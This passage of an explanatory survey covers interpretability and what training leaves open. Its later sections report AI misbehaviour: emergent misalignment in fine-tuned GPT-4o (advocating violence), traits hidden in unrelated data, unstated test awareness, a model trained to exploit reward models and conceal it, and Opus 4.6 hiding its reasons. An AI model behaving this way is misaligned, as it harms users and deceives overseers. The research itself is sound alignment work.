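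Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks did predict the diagnosis in the training images, retraining that classifier would probably produce the same fault, whereas retraining an underspecified model may produce a different fault or none.

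Seeds also matter in models much larger than BERT. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open language models with up to 671 billion weights to write insecure code, using two seeds for each. Three models began to complete unrelated sentences in harmful ways with one seed but not the other.

### Two algorithms that give the same answers

Networks can also give identical answers but compute them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. Some learned the Clock, Zhong and colleagues' name for the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which adds angles around a circle. Others learned the Pizza, a method nobody had described before.

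On a 12-hour dial, the Clock adds the angles of 8 and 6 to get 2. The Pizza takes the point halfway between 8 and 6, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2, such as 9 and 5 or 11 and 3, lie on one straight line through the center of the dial. The midpoints of pairs that add up to 3 lie on a slightly rotated line. The network can therefore find the answer from which line the midpoint is on or, with a little noise, which thin slice of the pizza it is in.

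The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the dial, 10 and 4 add up to 2, and 11 and 5 add up to 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the center, where all the lines meet. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, where *w* is the angle between neighboring numbers. This factor is 0.87 for numbers two hours apart, 0.26 for numbers five hours apart and 0 for opposite numbers. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and 100% when intact.

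The extra factor also let the researchers tell the methods apart. In that network, the right answer's score depended on the distance between the two inputs, as expected for a Pizza but not for a Clock. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

The method a network learned depended mainly on its design. The Clock has to multiply information about one input by information about the other, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ordinary neurons can compute one, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, which happened at a higher strength in wider networks. Many networks learned neither method, since only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect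 accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%.

Better-chosen test sentences were enough to tell McCoy's copies of BERT apart, but no list of right and wrong answers can separate a Clock from a Pizza, because both get every sum right. It is debatable whether they should count as two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders, and differ only in the details. If so, researchers have a better idea of what to look for in a new network, but they still have to look inside it to learn the details.

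### Narrow training with broad effects

Training data can leave open how a chatbot treats people. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

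According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study found that models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how often the effect occurs. A model trained on secure code did not show the effect. In another control, the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner in an example reproduced in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Models trained on those examples stayed aligned, so insecure code alone does not cause the problem. It seems to matter that the training answers include flaws without telling the user.

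The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in every field produced misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

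Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think the fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned from its pre-training text. They compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature (a pattern that corresponds to a concept) that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Training the insecure-code model on just 200 harmless examples removed its misalignment. This is easier to explain if the fine-tuning had strengthened an existing pattern than if it had taught the model something new.

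Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before any harmful training, they measured how close the activations for each test prompt were to the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, against −0.07 for the same models without the training. When the researchers instead instructed a model to play an evil character, harmfulness did not depend on distance. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

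These results are evidence against a complete change of character, but they fit a weaker version of Wang's account, in which a shared pattern becomes active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. The effect is also less predictable for any one prompt than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and explained between 20% and 50% of the variation.

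Researchers also differ on how easy the problem is to avoid. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of their 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is consistent with this link to size, since alignment fell in all four of its models, two from OpenAI and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies during training and found that, in the affected runs, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping early. Zhang and colleagues got less encouraging results with a model of 32 billion weights trained on risky financial advice. Misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell, and none of the learning schedules they tried gave much better behavior at the same loss.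 When they trained models on chemistry answers written by people on a public forum, the lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but even those caused some.

Mixing harmless data into the training set may only hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked aligned on the standard test questions. When the prompt related to coding, the models still gave misaligned answers, and did so more often the more insecure code the mixture contained.

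On one reading, the training examples fit both a model that writes bad code and a model that harms its users in general. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the general solution easier for training to reach. That would explain why the broad effect occurs, but not why the general solution is easier. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists three competing explanations, based on a latent persona, the intent that the data imply, and properties of the training process. Researchers have supported each one with different models and datasets, so no one can yet compare them fairly. The paper offers a shared test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero on it, so the test questions are not producing the effect.

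### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, a person who reads the training data can see that something is wrong with it. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also acquire a trait from data that show no sign of it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers first give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They have the teacher answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers that starts 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the teacher's answers and ask it to name its favorite animal. The student becomes more likely to name cats, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

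The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, which suggests that the numbers do not contain a message that any reader could decode. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's activations, a fixed pattern of numbers added to them when the teacher has the trait. When the researchers removed this pattern while the teacher was writing, students trained on its output hardly picked up the trait, even though the teacher was still instructed to have it. When they left out the instruction and added only the pattern, students did pick up the trait. The data had no visible connection to the trait in either case, so this is good evidence that the pattern carries it.

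Other researchers are still working out the limits of this effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire the teacher's trait and related ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so those results are hard to use as evidence for or against that explanation.

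A model can acquire a trait from a teacher model without training on any text the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the teacher had a hidden trait and acted as a judge, scoring the student's answers. The student trained only on its own answers, but it still picked up the trait through the scores.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict one result of training very well, and that is the loss. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) established that it falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow. A common form of this *scaling law* is

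*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*T*^*b*

where *N* is the number of weights and *T* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became, since nobody can predict every next word. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B* and the exponents from small models and then calculate the loss of a bigger one. Suppose *E* is 1.7, *a* is 0.3, and there is so much data that the last term hardly matters. If the middle term is 0.8 for a model with a billion weights, ten times as many weights will halve it, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5. The loss goes from 2.5 to 2.1, and with another tenfold increase to 1.9.

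A smooth loss does not guarantee a smooth score on a task. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, given that the earlier ones were right, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
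| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Between 0.50 and 0.80, the loss falls by 0.47 and the score rises by about 11 percentage points. Between 0.80 and 0.95, the loss falls by only 0.17, but the score rises by 49 points. Someone who looked only at the score would think the model was nearly useless and then suddenly became good.

Researchers disagree about *emergent abilities*, which Wei and colleagues (2022) defined as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, models score near chance until they reach a certain size, then improve sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps result from how performance is measured. All-or-nothing scoring produces a jump even if the model improves steadily, and the jump disappears when the score gives partial credit.

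Schaeffer's argument is right within limits, but it helps with forecasting only if someone knows which partial score to track. With *p* at 0.50, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so a test of 100 questions will probably show no correct answers. A developer who measured *p* could have predicted the improvement, but a user who needs exact answers would still see the tool suddenly start to work. Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent".

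Lourie and colleagues also counted how often such forecasts are possible. They reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other tasks, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend. Details of the experiment could change the result. Performance on a test of common-sense questions was irregular in one study and smooth in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. The 39% therefore applies only to one set of experiments, but it shows that irregular tasks are common among well-known tests.

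Task performance is hard to forecast partly because developers change the training data. In Lourie's analysis, the choice of text for measuring the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still describes the record of task forecasts as mixed, but it highlights a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pre-training data and the same loss had about the same capabilities, even when their size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) differed. Developers can therefore forecast average performance fairly well if they keep the data fixed. They can't forecast behavior on unusual inputs this way, because McCoy's 100 copies of BERT differed enormously on such inputs despite nearly equal test scores.

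### Image generators that a theory can predict

For some simple diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, researchers can calculate individual outputs in advance. In theory, a diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. At each step, the best estimate of the noise moves the picture toward the training images it could have come from. This pull gets stronger as the picture approaches one of them, until the picture becomes an exact copy. Real models often make new pictures, so they must fail to learn the task perfectly in some useful way.

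Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain this by the network's design. A convolutional network processes every part of an image with the same weights, and each output pixel depends only on a neighborhood around it. The network therefore cannot match the whole picture to one training image. Each neighborhood moves toward the most similar small patch from any training image, and distant neighborhoods can follow different images. Kamb and Ganguli derived an exact formula, requiring no training, for the best possible noise estimate under these two restrictions. In the simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image, and the neighborhoods are three pixels by three. The formula produces a huge number of black and white patterns, in which each pixel has the majority color of the nine pixels centered on it.

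The researchers gave the same starting noise to the formula and to trained networks, then compared the pictures, using four standard collections of small images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. The median *r*², where 1 is a perfect match, was between about 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the images and the type of network. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last rounds each neighborhood is less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can start to form in one part of the picture without any information about how many legs there already are.

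Kamb and Ganguli also had to measure in the trained networks how the size of the neighborhoods shrinks from round to round, because the training images and the architecture were not quite enough for these predictions. For faces, one type of network better matched a version of the theory in which each pixel's position in the image also matters. Still, the restrictions on a convolutional network leave a single best solution, and the trained networks came close to it, whereas BERT's design allowed both the grammatical solution and the shortcut.

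The theory fits less well once a network has attention, which connects distant parts of the image. On 100 pictures from a network with attention, trained on the everyday objects, the median *r*² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory in which the network only copies training images. But the network often turned the patchwork the theory predicted into a recognizable object, and the theory does not explain how. Generating more complex images requires models with attention that work on compressed versions of the pictures, and no comparable formula exists for those models yet.

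## How concepts are stored inside the network and read out

The data and the training objective don't fully determine what a network learns, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out. Single neurons are an obvious place to start, because a list of the active neurons would describe the input in readable terms if each neuron responded to only one thing, such as dogs or the color red. Some neurons in image-recognition networks come close to having a single meaning, such as those that respond to curves. Others respond to unrelated things, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives poetry and dice as an example. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

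Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated meanings *polysemantic*. Neurons can be polysemantic even in a layer that has at least as many neurons as features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. The first feature sets the neurons to 0.71 and 0.71, and the second sets them to −0.71 and 0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, so you can't interpret either neuron alone. But if you multiply each activation by 0.71 and add the results, you get about 1 when only the first feature is present and 0 when only the second is. Each feature has its own *direction*, a fixed pattern across the neurons. These two directions are at right angles, so the presence of one feature doesn't change the reading for the other.

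For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by directions rather than neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each feature reasonably well. Some overlap is unavoidable when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a layer with 4,000 neurons has room for only 4,000.

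### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. The network takes a list of feature values *x*, squeezes it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, and *W*ᵀ reads the features back along the same directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training can also adjust *b*, a constant for each feature, but we can treat it as zero for now.

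Suppose a network stores three features, A, B and C, in only two neurons. The features' directions are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is active, the activation is (1, 0). The readout for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. For B it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and for C it is also −0.5. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

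If A and B are both active, the activation is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU sets the −1 to 0. The two correct features remain, but each has only half its true strength because their directions partly cancel. Researchers call this *interference*. If all three features are active, the directions cancel completely and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no features are active.

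The alternative is to store A and B at right angles and leave out C. Which is better depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability *p*, and has the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise. A network that leaves out C always gets A and B right, and its best constant output for C is *p*, so its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle's squared error is 0 when at most one feature is active, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are, so its expected squared error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

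| Chance that a feature is active | Error if C is left out | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1/100 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

When *p* is below one third, the triangle has the smaller error, and at 1% its error is about 65 times smaller. The triangle makes errors only when features appear together, which becomes very rare as *p* falls, whereas a network without C makes an error every time C appears. Most things a text might mention, such as a particular town or actor, appear in far fewer than 1% of passages.

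Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on 20 features of decreasing importance, with 5 dimensions to store them in. Without the ReLU, a network stored only the five most important features. A network with the ReLU did the same when the features were always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, arranging the extra ones first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and then in other shapes.

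Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged in only two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring corners are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 at each neighbor, which ReLU alone does not remove. Setting the constant *b* to −0.31 removes the false readings but also lowers the true one from 1 to 0.69. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats this as lossy compression, in which extra capacity brings some distortion.

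A wide layer has much more room. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the triangle. How many features a layer can usefully hold also depends on the method that reads them. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. A slower method, which searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation, needs a width that grows only roughly in proportion to that number. This search would also fix the error in the triangle when A and B are active, because the smallest non-negative feature values that produce the activation (0.5, 0.87) are the true values, 1, 1, 0.

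Elhage and colleagues admit that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They chose the features, so they could check each readout against its true value. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers have to estimate them from the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns from the activations of the first. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of feature values *f*, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activation:

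*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*d *f* + *b*d

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature values:

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The penalty is necessary because a long list of features can rebuild the same activation in many ways. In the triangle, if only B is active, the values 0, 1, 0 rebuild the activation exactly, but so do 0.4, 1.4, 0.4, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first list and 0.22 for the second, so training favors the correct one. The penalty also makes the autoencoder learn values that are slightly too small. For example, lowering B from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Many newer versions avoid this shrinkage by allowing only a fixed number of active features.

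The features have no names, so after training, a person or a language model looks at the passages where a feature is most active and suggests a label.

In 2024, Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and extracted millions of features. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers fixed that feature at many times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues linked to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o also came from a sparse autoencoder. These results are good evidence that some of the directions affect behavior in ways that match their labels.

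The reconstructions are never exact, though. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when reconstructions replaced GPT-4's real activations, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Researchers can't tell from a list of active features whether the missing part is noise, features too rare for the autoencoder to learn, or structure that doesn't take the form of directions.

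The features also depend on the autoencoder. A small one may have a single feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra, geometry and statistics. A general feature can also fail to activate on a particular word because a more specific feature already covers it. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights find partly different features, so it is hard to tell which set, if either, the model uses.

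Good test scores do not settle this. Researchers commonly check how well a feature's description predicts when it is active, or how changing the feature affects the output. Shi and colleagues point out that the two tests support different claims, since a feature whose description predicts its activity well may play no part in what the network does. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

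In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The baseline was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labeled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training examples. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on those prompts, and the team moved much of its effort elsewhere. The comparison favors the probe because the researchers already knew what to look for and had labeled examples of it. Autoencoders could still be the better tool for an investigator without that knowledge or those examples.

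### Translating activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation with items from a fixed list. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes it in sentences. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and estimates the original activation. Training reduces the average of

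‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate.

Both models train at the same time. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on its error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation. So the verbalizer's reward falls if it leaves out a fact that helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

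This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The team therefore starts by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to list what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of a passage. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to between 60% and 80%. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if every guess were the average activation.

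Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions contained facts that should be present in the activations, such as a user's occupation when the text implies it. Scores on five such tests rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one classification test). A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing verbalizers.

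A stronger test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the line break already mention rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout one description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely.

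Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the hidden instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit contained no instruction to give one. The original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

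### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to investigate odd behavior in Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The autoencoders' descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five conversations, each involving a different reply language, the descriptions named that language long before the model wrote anything in it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, then searched the training data and found such examples.

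In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence an answer. A sparse autoencoder feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model processed the original problem, and it influenced the answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

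The team also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without writing that it did, because a model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in real use. For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as test-aware if the description of any one of them clearly referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

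There is no independent record of what the model represented, so the team could only check these figures indirectly, by changing the conditions. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested. The rate rose when the team added a pattern associated with being tested to the model's activations. These results support using the rate to compare evaluations, but not treating it as a probability. The method can also miss obvious cases. On a blackmail test, it found fewer test-aware transcripts than an ordinary reading did, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of very long answers.

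Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran an open-ended investigation, where autoencoder features might have an advantage over probes. Researchers had deliberately trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented University of Oxford study. An AI agent had to question the model and find the root cause of its odd behavior. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could succeed without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setup. They had features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected the quirks. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents about the invented study, ordinary search worked well and the natural language autoencoder's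 descriptions added nothing.

### Fluent descriptions that are false

The descriptions often include false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 check such claims against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject.

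Some signs help distinguish true claims from false ones. A claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this measure is too noisy to check a single claim. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training while the quality of the writing declined, so longer training does not look like a solution.

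A reader can catch a false claim about the text by looking at the text, but has no comparable way to check a claim that the model is planning something or suspects a trick. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible story from a few hints in the activation and describe things that are not there. The good results in the audit therefore depend a great deal on the follow-up work. The Russian descriptions would have been much weaker evidence if the team had not found the faulty training examples.

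The computation required is another limit. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the team considers it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs less computation and gives single words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call it the *Jacobian lens*, after the Jacobian, a table of rates of change.

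It improves on an older method, the *logit lens*. The last step of a language model turns the final layer's activation into a score for every token, and the logit lens applies that step directly to an earlier layer's activation. This works well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers, because they can represent the same word with a different pattern.

The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier pattern into the final one. For each number in a layer's activation, the researchers calculate how much a tiny increase would change every number in the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average these rates over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

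*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation of layer *l* at token *t*. To read an activation, a program multiplies it by *J*ₗ, applies the model's last step and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the last step uses the first as the score for "ant" and the second as the score for "spider". The logit lens applies this step directly to an earlier layer's activation, (1, 0.5), and gives "ant". Suppose also that, on average, raising the first number in that layer by 1 raises the final "ant" score by 0.5 and the final "spider" score by 2, while raising the second number by 1 raises only the "ant" score, by 1. The Jacobian lens uses these average effects, so it calculates a score of 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 for "ant" and 2 × 1 = 2 for "spider", and gives "spider".

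Averaging across passages matters because the surrounding text may be the only reason a pattern leads to a particular word in a single passage. A pattern that makes the word more likely across many passages is a better candidate for a general representation of that word. The lens therefore often finds words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the lens's list first in Claude Opus 4.5, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49.

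### Swapping one concept for another

A readout could still be a by-product that the network never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

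They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, each time replacing that step's concept with a random alternative. The model's top answer changed to the one that fit the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5. The "ant" direction might already contain some of "6", so that the swap simply inserts the answer. If so, replacing "spider" with "ant" should work in the same layers as replacing "8" with "6". The animal swap worked about 17% of the network's depth earlier, so the model seems to use the animal to find the number.

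The model can also use the same direction for several purposes. When the team replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, all the answers changed to fit China. This was one of the more successful swaps. Of 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer, rising to 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words worked least well. Either the model does small sums some other way, or the lens finds the wrong directions for those numbers.

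The swap had no effect on some other tasks. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing in perfect Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, so a word can be at the top of the list without affecting the task.

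In a broader test, the team removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero. Scores hardly changed for answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text, but translation, summaries and sonnets got much worse. On math word problems, the model lost much less accuracy if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced the hidden ones.

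These results are surprising because the lens captures at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues also estimated the direction for each unstated concept without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part carried roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the readable part from changing as a result. For this kind of question, the answer depends mostly on a small part of the activation. For tasks such as continuing a Spanish text, the model relies mostly on information the lens does not read.

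The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in a document, appears as two separate words. It does not show how words relate to each other, so a list with "dog", "man" and "bite" does not show who bites whom. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

### An outside review and later lenses

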